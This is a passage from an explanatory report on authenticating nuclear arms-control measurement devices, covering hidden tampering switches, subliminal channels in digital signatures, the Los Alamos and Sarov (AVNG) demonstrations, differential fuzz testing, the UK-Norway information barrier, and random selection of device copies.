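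So the inspector has to look inside the machine to catch a careful cheat. Tolk lists several methods, including comparing parts with a trusted copy using X-rays and microscopes, and closely reading all the source code. He also recommends "blind buys", anonymous purchases of hardware and software, so that an adversary does not know which parts to alter before they arrive. These measures could find a switch whatever its trigger, provided that inspectors understand everything they see. But they apply only to the machine being examined, and the inspector has to know that the same machine, unaltered, will later measure the warhead.

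### After the measurement

The obvious time to look for tampering is straight after the measurement. In Vavrek and colleagues' proposal, the inspector then gets the equipment back, repeats the test sequence and compares the results. They based this procedure on New START, whose detectors were not supposed to measure anything secret. A host would be unlikely to agree to it if the equipment had just measured a warhead and might still hold secret data.

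In Tolk's account, inspectors can take a randomly selected machine to their laboratory at any stage before it measures a sensitive item, but never afterwards. He concludes that such machines need the best available seals, because inspectors must rely on the seals instead of a later examination. Vavrek and colleagues also suggest running the second test sequence just before the real measurement, to catch code that would delete itself after use. This avoids handing over a machine that has held secrets, but it cannot detect changes made between the test and the measurement.

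The host's refusal to hand over the machine is odd, because certification should already have established that the machine keeps no secret data once the power is off. If the host fully believed its own certification, it could hand over the machine and lose nothing. The host probably refuses because it could not recover a design secret that left on a memory chip. It could destroy the memory and hand over the rest, but that would also destroy any switch hidden in the memory. A measurement that never recorded the secret would remove the main reason to refuse.

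### Two sound parts, one unsound whole

Engineers often try to make a system trustworthy by building it from trustworthy parts. The composition problem is that this can fail, because each part's guarantee depends on conditions that may no longer hold once the parts are combined.

An inspector can trust a detector with an open display because every reading is there to check. If a barrier reliably lets out only one bit, the host can trust it after checking everything that comes out. Putting the barrier around the detector doesn't make either one faulty, but it hides the readings that gave the inspector a reason to trust the detector.

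Composition can also damage secrecy. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, found an example while working on treaty verification in the 1970s. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

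Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) describes a plan in which giant trucks would have moved 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report a single bit, missile or no missile, to Moscow through an American monitoring station. To stop the Americans from faking reports, the sensor would add a digital signature, a number calculated from the message with a secret key. Without the key, the Americans could not forge a signature that would pass the Soviets' check.

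The one-bit report kept the American secret, and the signature protected the Soviets from false reports. Combining them created a leak, because many signature schemes allow several valid signatures for the same message, and a sensor can send extra information by choosing among them. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Ten hidden bits, which have 1,024 possible values, would be enough to identify a silo.

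Simmons (1985) explains the simplest version in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. The sender has two secret encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text under the host's key. The host decrypts the message, finds the text it expected and lets the message through. The receiver knows both secret keys, so it can encrypt the text again with each to see which one the sender used, and that choice carries one hidden bit.

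A signature scheme invented by Taher ElGamal can carry far more. It uses a public prime number *p* and a public base *w*. The signer has a permanent secret number *u* and is supposed to pick a new random number *r* for each message *m*. The signature consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, where

*x* = *w*ʳ (mod *p*) and *m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

Here "mod" means keeping only the remainder after division. A dishonest signer replaces the random *r* with a hidden message. A receiver who has been told *u* can recover it, because the second equation gives

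*r* = (*m* − *ux*)/*y* (mod *p* − 1),

provided that the division is possible. Everyone else sees an ordinary, valid signature. The hidden message can be about as long as the open one.

A sensor could also hide data in a signature without this algebra. Anderson points out that in a related scheme, the Digital Signature Algorithm, a device can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature have the required values, which would take about a thousand attempts on average. More generally, Simmons warns that any redundant information designers add to a message, whether for signatures, authentication or error correction, might allow a hidden channel.

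Some of the history is uncertain, but the mathematics does not depend on it. Writing on ScienceBlogs in 2018, the cryptography writer Klaus Schmeh passes on a reader's doubt that the SALT II treaty required any cut in Minuteman missiles, and suggests that Simmons may have been thinking of the later MX missile. Schmeh also reports that experts had already approved the protocol when Simmons saw it, and that the US National Security Agency accepted the flaw in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributes to its cost.

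The agency had a point about prevention. Anderson recommends a signature scheme that involves no random choices, so the device can't use them to hide a message. In Desmedt's (1988) *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, the host relays the exchange between sender and receiver, multiplying the numbers in it by random numbers of its own. This scrambles any hidden message but still lets the receiver confirm who sent the open one. Desmedt acknowledges that a sender could hide a little information in its public key, and that hidden signals in the timing of messages need a separate remedy. Designers can therefore close this kind of leak, but only after someone has examined the parts together and noticed it.

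A secure signature doesn't solve the inspector's problem with the device either, because it can show which machine sent a green light but not whether that machine was rigged. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons considers two parties that are both "presumed deceitful", but he assumes that the system collecting the data is sound. He therefore only has to prevent them from forging, changing or resending the data.

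### How far the two sides disagree

MacArthur and colleagues think people exaggerate the conflict, at least in design. They list 14 principles for a good measurement system, and both sides need ten of them, including simplicity, openness, fully inspectable parts and complete documentation. Both sides also want to ban "black boxes", meaning any part of the machine they do not fully understand.

Only four principles matter mainly to one side. The host cares most that the machine reveals nothing when it fails and stores no secrets when it is off. The inspector cares most about protection from unauthorised access and features that reveal tampering, which the host needs less because the machine is in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues add that neither side has reason to oppose the other's principles.

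This is a good argument that one machine can both protect secrets and give sound results. A simple, well-documented machine is easier for both sides to check, and a designer should not trade one side's needs against the other's without good reason. But the two principles that matter mainly to the inspector, access and tampering, concern what happens to the machine after it is built. Two governments could agree on the whole design and still disagree about who keeps the finished machine overnight. MacArthur and colleagues accept this, so their proposal includes random selection and a chain of custody as well as joint design.

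They also assume that both sides are committed to the treaty, and don't address the case where one is not. That assumption is reasonable at the design stage, since a government that doesn't want an agreement can refuse one. It is much less suitable for judging soundness, which has to hold against a host that signed the treaty and intends to cheat.

*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) explains why the two sides remain antagonistic even when they work together. AVNG, short for Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays, is the Russian version of the Trilateral machine. According to Luke, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, the host's first aim is to protect its secrets and its second is to keep to its declaration, while the inspector's main aim is to make sure that it does. Because the host cannot share everything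 it knows about the item, the inspector naturally distrusts the measurements, and this distrust grows with the sensitivity of the item.

The distrust arises even when everyone acts in good faith. An honest host has to withhold the same data as a dishonest one, so the inspector cannot tell them apart by how much they hide.

Luke also expects the host to provide the equipment, even when both sides have designed it. Any machine in a nuclear plant has to meet the plant's rules on safety, health, the environment and security, with or without a treaty. This gives the host a strong practical claim to be the last to have access to the equipment, and the host then has to convince the inspector that it cannot influence the result. Luke still concludes that adversaries can design a machine together, though it takes a great deal of work. On the AVNG project, the Americans' first step towards authentication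 was to insist on joint measurements of plutonium standards, which Luke admits was not ideal.

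## Testing the device on items that are not secret

The joint measurements that the Americans wanted on the AVNG project require a machine with two modes. The open mode shows the inspector the gamma spectrum, the neutron counts and the values calculated from them, and the secure mode shows only the lights.

A machine that measured correctly in the open mode but always turned on the green lights in the secure mode would pass every open test. The part that does the measuring should therefore receive no signal showing which mode the machine is in, and the mode should affect only what reaches the inspector. American and Russian laboratories each built a two-mode machine and demonstrated it to the other side.

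### Los Alamos, August 2000

The American machine was the one that checked six attributes at the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* dates the event to 16 August 2000, White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, gives 14 to 17 August 2000, and Bukharin, in *Russian and US technology development*, also has August 2000. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* puts it in August 2001, but that can't be right, because Langner, Landry and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States*, described it at a conference in July 2001 as an event of the previous summer.

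According to White, the Americans had two aims. They wanted to show the Russians that a machine could measure a classified component without releasing secrets, and to convince them that an inspector could fully authenticate such a machine. The classified component was a pit from an American nuclear weapon. The demonstration went as follows:

1. The operators started the machine after the first Russian visitors had arrived.
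2. They measured the background radiation, calibrated the energy scale and ran a check on the neutron counter.
3. In the open mode, they measured two objects that were not secret. One was a lopsided array of plutonium metal plates with a high share of plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide.
4. They put the machine in the secure mode and measured the pit.
5. They measured one of the two open objects again, this time in the secure mode. The Russians chose the oxide.
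6. They showed that the security watchdog shut the machine down if someone tried to breach the barrier.
7. They shut down and secured the machine, then invited the visitors to come closer, examine the equipment and question the experts.

The Americans chose the open objects well, because some of them should have failed, letting the visitors see that the machine was able to show red. The plates should have failed the tests for isotopic ratio and symmetry, and the oxide should have failed the test for absence of oxide. The pit passed all six tests. The machine measured the six attributes at the same time, which took about an hour.

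Only step 5 compares the two modes directly. The visitors had already seen the full data for the oxide, so they knew which lights it should produce in the secure mode. A machine that always showed green in the secure mode would have failed this test. Because the Russians chose the object, the Americans also could not prepare for just one of the two.

However, the Americans could have prepared for both, and their operators knew what was in the chamber at every step. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) points out that an information barrier protects a hidden switch from detection. An operator with such a switch would leave it off for the oxide and turn it on for the pit, and the remeasurement could not have revealed this.

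The demonstration achieved its first aim much more clearly than its second. An earlier American prototype, shown in June 1999, was not certified for secret items, but a year later the United States trusted a machine enough to put a real pit in it with a Russian delegation present. Bukharin took the event as a sign that the technology for plutonium was generally mature. On authentication, White says only that the Americans documented the machine extensively, as if Russia were going to authenticate it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron class the machine as a "host-driven" design, in which one side designs, builds and certifies the machine and the other then gets an often very limited chance to check it.

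### Two computers and a one-way link

The Russian machine, AVNG, took longer. The two sides signed the contract in November 2001, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, finished assembling the complete system in 2009. AVNG checked the three Trilateral attributes.

The AVNG's designers tried to use hardware to keep the measurement independent of the mode. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the machine has two computers. The control computer reads the sensors on the doors and the container, and decides whether the machine may enter the open mode. The measurement computer collects data from the detectors, calculates the mass and the isotopic ratio, and compares them with the thresholds. Information can pass only from the measurement computer to the control computer. The measurement computer therefore receives no information about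 the type of container and should carry out the same operations on whatever is inside.

The control computer uses a belt of optical sensors to check whether the container has the grooves that mark its contents as not secret. *AVNG System Software* (Modenov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) describes the programs that run on the two computers. Both use eCos, a small operating system with published source code, because the specification required all the code to be open to expert analysis. The programmers used the same code on both computers where they could, which also leaves an inspector less to read. In each computer, a supervising process monitors how quickly the other processes take turns. If the speed goes outside fixed limits, the computer treats this as a failure and shuts the system down.

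The one-way link is better than a promise that the software will ignore the mode, because it removes the most convenient trigger for a hidden switch and an inspector can check it by looking at the wiring. But the measurement computer still receives the radiation data, which may be enough to distinguish a test object from a weapon part. The test objects at Sarov contained plutonium oxide, which emits a gamma line from oxygen that plutonium metal does not. If the secret items were metal, a rigged program could look for that line and give correct results whenever it was present.

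The open mode also used an external screen, which the operators removed before the secure measurement. An inspector would want to make sure the measurement computer could not detect whether the screen was connected.

### The plutonium reference sources

To test a machine with a threshold of 2 kilograms, the two sides needed kilograms of plutonium that was not secret. Livke, Hauck and colleagues describe in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* how Russia made four plutonium sources for the tests. The Mayak plant extracted the plutonium from the spent fuel of two types of power reactor. As the plant switched from one fuel to the other, the isotopic mix of its output gradually changed, and staff picked batches with the ratios they needed. They sealed the oxide powder in welded steel containers, which then went inside grooved storage containers.

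A Russian power-engineering institute analysed ten samples of each mixture for isotopic composition, and the Russian standards agency certified the results. The table shows the certified values, the lights each source should turn on, and how the operators used it at the demonstration in June 2009. All four sources should also turn on the green light for the presence of plutonium.

| Plutonium mass | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Light for ratio below 0.1 | Light for mass above 2 kg | Measurements at the demonstration |
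|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.994 kg | 0.072 | Green | Red | Two in the open mode |
| 3.477 kg | 0.072 | Green | Green | One in the open mode |
| 0.999 kg | 0.254 | Red | Red | Two in the open mode, one in the secure mode |
| 2.006 kg | 0.107 | Red | Green | None listed |

The 2.006-kilogram source is the hardest test because it is close to both thresholds, but *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, does not include it in its list of measurements. Its mass is only 6 grams above the threshold. In slides with the same title as the paper on the sources, Livke, Bulatov and colleagues (2010) report that neutron counting before delivery gave a mass 4.5 per cent, or about 90 grams, away from the certified value. With an error of that size, a correctly working machine could show either colour for mass, which would have made the source awkward to show visitors. Neutron results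 for the other three sources were within 2 per cent of their certificates. For the two sources that the institute could measure in a calorimeter, which finds the mass from the heat the plutonium gives off, the difference was less than half a per cent.

According to *Testing the AVNG*, the Russian team had tested the thresholds on reference sources before the visitors came. In June 2009 the Americans therefore saw how the machine behaved well away from its thresholds. This is also where it should operate in a real inspection, since the host wants a wide margin.

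### Sarov, June 2009

The American observers were never in the same room as the machine. AVNG and the plutonium were in a secure area of the laboratory, and the Americans sat in a conference room outside it, connected by telephone. Each morning, the Russian operators made measurements while a camera recorded continuously. In the afternoon, the Americans watched the recording with Russian experts, who answered their questions.

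The Americans therefore needed some assurance that the recording was genuine. Every morning they gave the Russians an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They telephoned requests to "smile and wave at the camera" and later checked that the operators had done so at the right time. They also received printouts of the open-mode results to compare with the screen in the video. At one point they chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next.

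On the first day, the operators calibrated the machine, measured the background, and then used the open mode to measure the two sources with a ratio of 0.072. On the second day, they measured the source with a ratio of 0.254, measured the lighter of the first day's sources again, and tested a fake source. The fake contained californium, which emits neutrons as plutonium does, and europium, which emits gamma rays at many energies but not at plutonium's.

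On the third day, the operators compared the modes. They measured the 0.254 source once more in the open mode, then filled in the groove on its container so that the sensors would treat it as a secret item. They took away the external screen, closed the doors, set the intrusion alarms and measured the same plutonium again. This time only the lights showed the result.

The operators spent the rest of the day testing faults. They opened the door to the electronics room while the machine was in secure mode, opened the neutron counter in the middle of a measurement, pressed the emergency stop, and cut the power at the circuit breaker. At the Americans' request, they also tried to calibrate the machine with an empty container.

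Kondratov and colleagues report that every measurement of a test object produced the correct pattern of lights, and that the detailed results in the open mode matched the container's contents. The calibration with the empty container failed, as it should have. After the intrusions and power failures, the computers carried out a controlled shutdown and then switched off the system.

These results are good evidence that AVNG was accurate. It distinguished heavy sources from light ones, low ratios from high ones, and plutonium from an imitation, and it showed the correct lights for the same object in both modes. A programming error or a bad calibration would probably have shown up during the three days. The shutdown tests mattered more to the host because they were meant to show that the device would not reveal secrets.

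The evidence that AVNG's results were genuine is much weaker. The source in the secure test should have turned on two red lights, whereas a cheating host would need false green ones. Everyone in the secure area knew it was a test, so if they had a switch for faking green lights, it would have been off. The baggage tags showed that the video was new, and the telephone calls showed that the people in it were responding live, but neither could show that the lights were connected to the detectors. No secret item went into the machine at Sarov, so the demonstration tested secrecy less rigorously than the one at Los Alamos, though White reports that AVNG was certified for use at the Russian site.

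Thron and colleagues write that authentication will generally not give absolute confidence and has to come from many layers of evidence, including the machine's design, the seals, the random choices and the video. These layers are useful, but at Sarov Russia controlled most of them. It made the sources, measured them, built the machine and operated the camera.

The tests also depend on some trust in the reference sources. Suppose a machine reported twice the true mass and its reference sources contained half the plutonium stated on their certificates. The two errors would cancel in every open test. The host could then remove half the plutonium from each weapon part, and the machine would still report the full amount. Russia had little to gain from such a trick at a demonstration, but a treaty would give it a motive. The Americans checked the analysis of the institute's measurements, and the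 video showed the operators checking the seals the institute had applied. Whiteson and MacArthur had recommended a stronger check in 1999, in which inspectors would measure the host's reference material on site with their own equipment.

### Tests that the host cannot anticipate

A better test would be what Whiteson and MacArthur call a blind test, in which the inspector puts an object in the machine without the host knowing what it is, and the machine has to give the correct result. A hidden switch would not help an operator cheat, because the operator would not know when to use it.

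The test object has to contain kilograms of plutonium. The host country's own rules require it to account for and guard all the plutonium on its territory, so an inspector can hardly bring in a container whose contents the host doesn't know. Whiteson and MacArthur thought that a truly blind test might be impossible for this reason. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues thought the two sides could produce standards that the host owned and the inspector trusted, but found it difficult to imagine how anyone could put one in the device without the host knowing which it was.

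They suggested using an electronic pulse generator instead. It would replace the detectors and send the machine pulses like those a real object produces. The inspector could change the settings in private, so that the machine appeared to be measuring 1 kilogram of plutonium at one moment and 3 kilograms the next, without any plutonium in the building.

American experts demonstrated a generator for neutron pulses at a Trilateral workshop in November 2000. Langner and colleagues reported that it could not yet run fast enough to imitate a large plutonium source. It also did not imitate the detector's dead time, the short period after each pulse when the detector cannot register another. An upgrade was under way, and two American laboratories were working on generators for gamma pulses.

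An inspector could use a generator like this to find a switch that responded to an operator's choice, but it would not test the detectors. The host would also have to let the inspector plug the generator into a machine that would later hold secrets, and would presumably want to examine the generator first. MacArthur and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody had studied in detail the consequences of using either pulse generators or reference sources.

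### Replaying random settings

Vavrek and colleagues' differential fuzz testing needs no secret test object because the settings are secret. The name comes from software testing, where programmers feed random inputs, or "fuzz", to a program to see whether it crashes. "Differential" means that the tester compares two sets of outputs. Here, each random setting is a challenge to the machine, and the resulting spectrum is its response.

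The inspector keeps the list of settings secret and takes measurements at each one before and after the host has the machine for certification. The inspector does not need to calculate the expected spectra, because the earlier run provides them. In the test against code that worked only at a certain hour, Vavrek and colleagues varied the computer's clock, the detector's pulse width (between 0.75 and 2 microseconds) and its gain (between 0.5 and 1.2).

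Two honest spectra will never match exactly, because radioactive decay is random. Vavrek and colleagues therefore compare them with a version of the chi-squared statistic. Let *p*ⱼ be the number of counts in channel *j* the first time and *p*′ⱼ the number the second time. With *J* channels, the statistic is

χ²/ν = (1/*J*) Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *p*′ⱼ)² / (*p*ⱼ + *p*′ⱼ).

Each fraction divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum. The sum is roughly the squared difference that chance alone would produce on average, because the variance of a random count is about equal to the count itself. A channel with 100 counts the first time and 110 the second contributes 100/210, or about 0.5, which is unremarkable. If nothing has changed, the average over all the channels should be close to 1. A much higher average means that the machine is behaving differently.

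The detector had 1,024 channels. The alarm threshold was 2 in the test with the clock and had to be raised to 4 in the test against code that corrected suspicious totals. The method detected both kinds of tampering.

The formula also shows how much cheating the test could miss. If the hidden code adds a fraction *f* to every channel and the average channel holds *n* counts, the statistic rises by roughly

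*f*²*n*/(2 + *f*).

The spectrum needs about 200,000 counts in total for a 10 per cent addition to raise the statistic from 1 to 2, and about 20 million for a 1 per cent addition to do the same. Collecting 20 million counts at the same rate would lengthen each measurement from half a minute to 50 minutes, and the sequence of 100 would take about three and a half days. A host who stole a little from each of many warheads would be much harder to catch than one who took a tenth from each.

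A lower alarm level would help. If chance were the only source of variation, the average over 1,024 channels would usually stay within about 0.1 of its expected value, and an alarm level of 2 would be far higher than necessary. The main obstacle is that the sodium iodide detector's gain drifts with temperature, which stretches or squeezes the whole spectrum and makes honest measurements look different. Vavrek and colleagues limited this drift by running both sequences in the same place within a few hours, but a treaty inspector might have to wait weeks between them and work in another country. The team suggests detector materials that are less sensitive to their surroundings, and warns that a circuit to stabilise the gain would give the host another part to tamper with.

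False alarms also accumulate. If each comparison has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, a sequence of 100 will produce at least one about 10 per cent of the time. The inspector would then be accusing an honest host, so a treaty would need rules about how many alarms count as evidence of cheating.

Vavrek and colleagues propose monitoring the computer's running time as well as the spectra. Code that adds counts may have to adjust the recorded arrival times of all the other counts so that the gaps between them still look random, and this extra work could noticeably change the running time. Code that deletes counts at random needs no such adjustment, so the check would help only against some kinds of tampering.

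The method also assumes that the inspector can test the same detector before and after the host has had it. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) relaxes this condition by recording the baseline on one detector and running the check on another. The check still detected a representative tampering attempt. The paper presents this as a fallback, which seems right, because ordinary differences between the two detectors make it harder to notice a small change caused by tampering.

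Combining fuzz testing with a two-mode machine would give the inspector whole spectra to compare instead of a few lights. But the machine would still have few settings to vary, and a switch that responded only to the radiation from a secret item would stay off throughout an open test. Vavrek and colleagues regard fuzz testing as one of several tools for making cheating too difficult or expensive. They add that if the two sides built several copies of the machine, inspectors could run a different sequence on each at once and cover more settings in the same time.

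## Joint design and random selection of the device

Cliff and colleagues record two proposals that the Trilateral Initiative's working group considered for assuring IAEA inspectors that nobody had tampered with the equipment. The agency could build the machine and let the two states review it, which might take as long as 18 months. Alternatively, the states could build several copies, and the agency would take one away to examine and put the others under seal. The working group thought the second plan was more workable.

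Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, wrote that security rules would also require the country where the inspections took place to manufacture all such instruments and certify them, including against espionage. Shea, who ran the IAEA's Trilateral office, said the agency could not use its normal authentication practices under these limits and that authentication remained its "most challenging" task. The Initiative ended a year later without settling how to authenticate the equipment.

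### Who supplies the machine

Usually, one side designs and builds the equipment, and the opposing side then has to check it. MacArthur and colleagues point out that in most IAEA safeguards inspections, the inspector supplies the equipment. At the American demonstration of August 2000, the host supplied it.

In joint development, the two sides design the device together, cooperate as far as they can on building and testing it, and each receive one made to the agreed design. Neither side then has to start from nothing when it checks the other's work.

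Engineers at Sandia have instead proposed that the host and the inspector supply different parts of the device. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a barrier with a "red" side, which processes the secret data, and a "black" side, which communicates the result. The host supplies the red side's hardware, and the inspector supplies its firmware, the program stored in that hardware. Each also brings its own black side, so neither has to rely on the other's display.

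This division addresses each side's main fear fairly well. A host worries most about a hidden transmitter or memory chip, and an inspector about a program that turns on a green light for a fake warhead. But the inspector's program would run on the host's processor, and a rigged processor could change the result. The host would also have to make sure that the inspector's program could not hide secrets in the result, as Simmons's missile sensor could have done in its signatures.

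| Supplier | What the host still has to check | What the inspector still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Every part, for anything that could record or transmit a secret | That the host changed nothing during its review |
| Host | Little, since its own staff built the machine | Every part, often with little time or access |
| Both, from a joint design | That each finished copy reveals nothing | That the copy in the plant matches the design |
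| Host for the hardware, inspector for the program | That the program puts no secrets into the result | That the hardware runs the program faithfully |

### What joint design can settle

An inspector needs to know both whether the machine could work and whether it is working. *Joint Development* (MacArthur, 2011) argues that joint design helps with the first question but does not directly address the second. Inspectors who helped with the design understand what the machine can do. They can ask for windows in the cabinets and simple circuit layouts, and they gain confidence from fixing faults with the host's engineers. But this experience does not show whether the machine in the host's plant years later is the one they designed.

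MacArthur therefore warns of a false sense of security. The British and Norwegian governments later described the same danger after their own joint project. Researchers at King's College London, who worked with the two governments on student exercises, distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. People who work together for years may mistake their trust in each other for confidence in the process.

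Manufacturing is harder to share than design. MacArthur suggests that if one side supplies an instrument, the other could watch its construction, receive an identical one, build an identical one, or pick at random from a collection of parts. An identical instrument kept in the inspector's own country is useful only if the inspector can show that the host's instrument still matches it.

The Russian machine, AVNG, is the main example of joint design between rivals, although MacArthur and colleagues say it explored some of the issues but was not a true joint development.

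Luke thinks the project succeeded partly because the problem was narrow. The machine had to check three attributes of plutonium, and both sides assumed from the start that all three needed an information barrier. The Russians therefore did not have to analyse what each measurement might reveal, a discussion that the Americans could not have joined. Luke is unsure how the design would have gone if the two sides had first had to agree on the attributes. Negotiators of a treaty covering whole warheads, or uranium as well as plutonium, would probably have to start by debating which attributes to check.

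The engineers also needed to talk freely about technical matters. In the early years they met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and emailed whenever they liked, and Luke still thinks they should have communicated more. The work took far too long, with more than seven years between the contract and the demonstration at Sarov, partly because of budgets and policymakers. Many of the staff changed during that time, which Luke says caused delays. The turnover must also have weakened authentication, since much of what an inspector gains from joint design is the knowledge held by the people who took part.

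Luke goes further and argues that work on "advanced information barriers" without a treaty is a waste of resources, because a barrier has to fit particular measurements and a particular analysis of what they could reveal. The British-Norwegian project is a good test of that view, since no treaty required its device.

### The British-Norwegian barrier

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007, the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. A Norwegian study group had argued that scientists in the nuclear-weapon states had kept most of the discussion of these devices to themselves, so even a barrier that worked perfectly might fail to convince other countries. The group wanted those countries involved early. The NPT limited what the partners could discuss, and they used no information that could help anyone make a weapon.

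Norway and the United Kingdom each built one prototype from the same design. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a germanium detector connected to a lightweight, battery-powered box of standard commercial electronics. In this early version, an indicator light showed whether the detector had found cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that stood in for plutonium.

Both prototypes worked in an exercise in Norway in June 2009. The countries exchanged roles to avoid spreading weapon knowledge, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and British inspectors followed a mock bomb through its dismantlement. The host supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area. Nobody authenticated it, and the teams worked on the assumption that someone had. Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation observed the project, attribute this omission to the difficulty of authentication.

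The design let the inspector ask the host to replace any module before a measurement, and then examine the one removed. After the measurement, every module except the data processor could be available for inspection. This exception protects the host, because the data processor handles the secret spectrum, but it also leaves unexamined the part where a cheat would most naturally hide a false program.

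By 2015 the barrier could measure plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a second paper by the two countries, explains that it tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. The Trilateral test used the inverse ratio, so a value below 0.1 in that test is equivalent to a value above 10 in this one. The ratio does not depend on mass, so a small piece of weapons-grade plutonium has the same value as a whole pit.

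The team wrote two versions of the software, both carrying out the same calculation, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One is in Ada, a high-level programming language that a program called a compiler translates into the binary code the processor runs. The other is in assembly language, whose instructions correspond closely to the processor's own and need only a simple translation. An inspector can follow Ada more easily but has to trust the compiler or check its output. Assembly code is more tedious to read, but less can go wrong when it is translated into binary. In their 2015 paper, the partners did not say which version was easier to authenticate.

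In autumn 2012 the team tested the barrier at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, watched. The plutonium samples weighed hundreds of grams each and covered a range of isotopic ratios. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tried it on internationally recognised standard samples. Tests on these samples provided better evidence than tests on the sources at Sarov, which Russia had made and measured itself.

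Norway and the United Kingdom used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory, but they gave no figures in the paper. They consider it more important to work out how to interpret a light when nobody outside the host country knows the item's true ratio. A single laboratory error rate would not be enough for this, because an error is much more likely near the threshold than far from it.

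Norwegian scientists later found weaknesses in the analysis. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019), Reistad, Syed and colleagues reanalysed data from the plutonium samples and reported preliminary results showing a few discrepancies in how the software fitted peaks in the spectrum. They also thought the software's designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (2021), Syed, Hustveit and colleagues applied the method to spent reactor fuel. The ratios agreed well with those from PC-FRAM, an existing program for measuring isotopic composition, but other radioactive substances in the fuel caused some discrepancies.

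Those discrepancies matter because the host decides what else goes into the container, and a dishonest host might exploit them. Two governments designed this software together and neither was trying to cheat, yet it still had faults that might help someone get a false result from it. Others could test the algorithm because the partners had published it in detail.

Norway and the United Kingdom stress that the barrier is "a research tool" and that several problems would make it difficult to use in a real inspection. One came up in December 2010, when Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons site for another exercise. For security reasons, the hosts would not describe how they had built the warhead container, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or the detector would work on it. The inspectors also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement, and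 they left without a suitable inspection plan.

The partners accept Luke's point that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind may be unusable in practice, but they still see value in trying it out in specific scenarios to find the problems. Their own experience supports this view. The barrier is far from ready for a treaty, but the project showed that an inspector needs to know about the container and the room as well as the device. A treaty's negotiators would otherwise have discovered this late. The partners recommend that any joint design begin with a full specification of the data, analysis, hardware and software, and cover the equipment's whole life, including delivery and removal.

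### Six steps

In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues combined joint design with the Trilateral group's idea of several copies:

1. The two sides develop the machine together, and each keeps a "gold copy" of the agreed design for reference.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. Both sides seal the remaining copies, which serve as spares.
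4. Specialists in the inspector's own country examine the copies taken there.
5. The two sides test the chosen machine together in the host's plant.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

This procedure lets each side inspect the equipment in private. The host does so in step 2, before any machine goes near a warhead. The inspector does so in step 4, using any test it likes on the copies it takes to its laboratory. The laboratory never returns those copies, so nothing it does to them can endanger a secret. Tolk notes that such tests often destroy the equipment, which would be unacceptable for the machine in the plant.

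The procedure depends on the copies being identical. If they are, an examination of one is evidence about all of them.

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, an earlier paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, cautions that people treat random selection as a panacea. The inspector still has to examine the hardware and software, but can do so elsewhere and with more time. In return, the inspector has to know that since the selection nobody has altered the machine in the plant or the copies on their way home.

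### The odds with ten copies

Suppose the host presents ten copies and has altered *k* of them. The inspector chooses one to use and four to take apart. The host gets away with cheating only if the machine in use is one of the altered copies and all four of the others are clean. If the examination never misses an alteration, the probability is

(*k*/10) × C(10 − *k*, 4)/C(9, 4),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. The first factor is the chance that the inspector uses an altered machine. The second is the chance that the four copies for examination, drawn from the nine that remain, all come from the 10 − *k* clean ones. With two altered copies this gives 2/10 × 70/126, or about 11 per cent.

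| Copies altered | Altered machine in use and no alteration found | Inspector finds at least one altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 67% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 83% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 93% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 7 or more | 0% | 100% |

In the remaining cases, the inspector finds nothing but happens to use a clean machine.

The host has the best chance of success if it alters two copies. A host that feared exposure would alter only one, because that reduces its chance of being caught from 67 to 40 per cent and its chance of success by only about one percentage point. A 40 per cent risk is still large for a one-in-ten chance of success, and the risk grows with repetition. If the two sides drew from ten new copies at each of five inspections, a host that altered one copy every time would have about an 8 per cent chance of never being caught.

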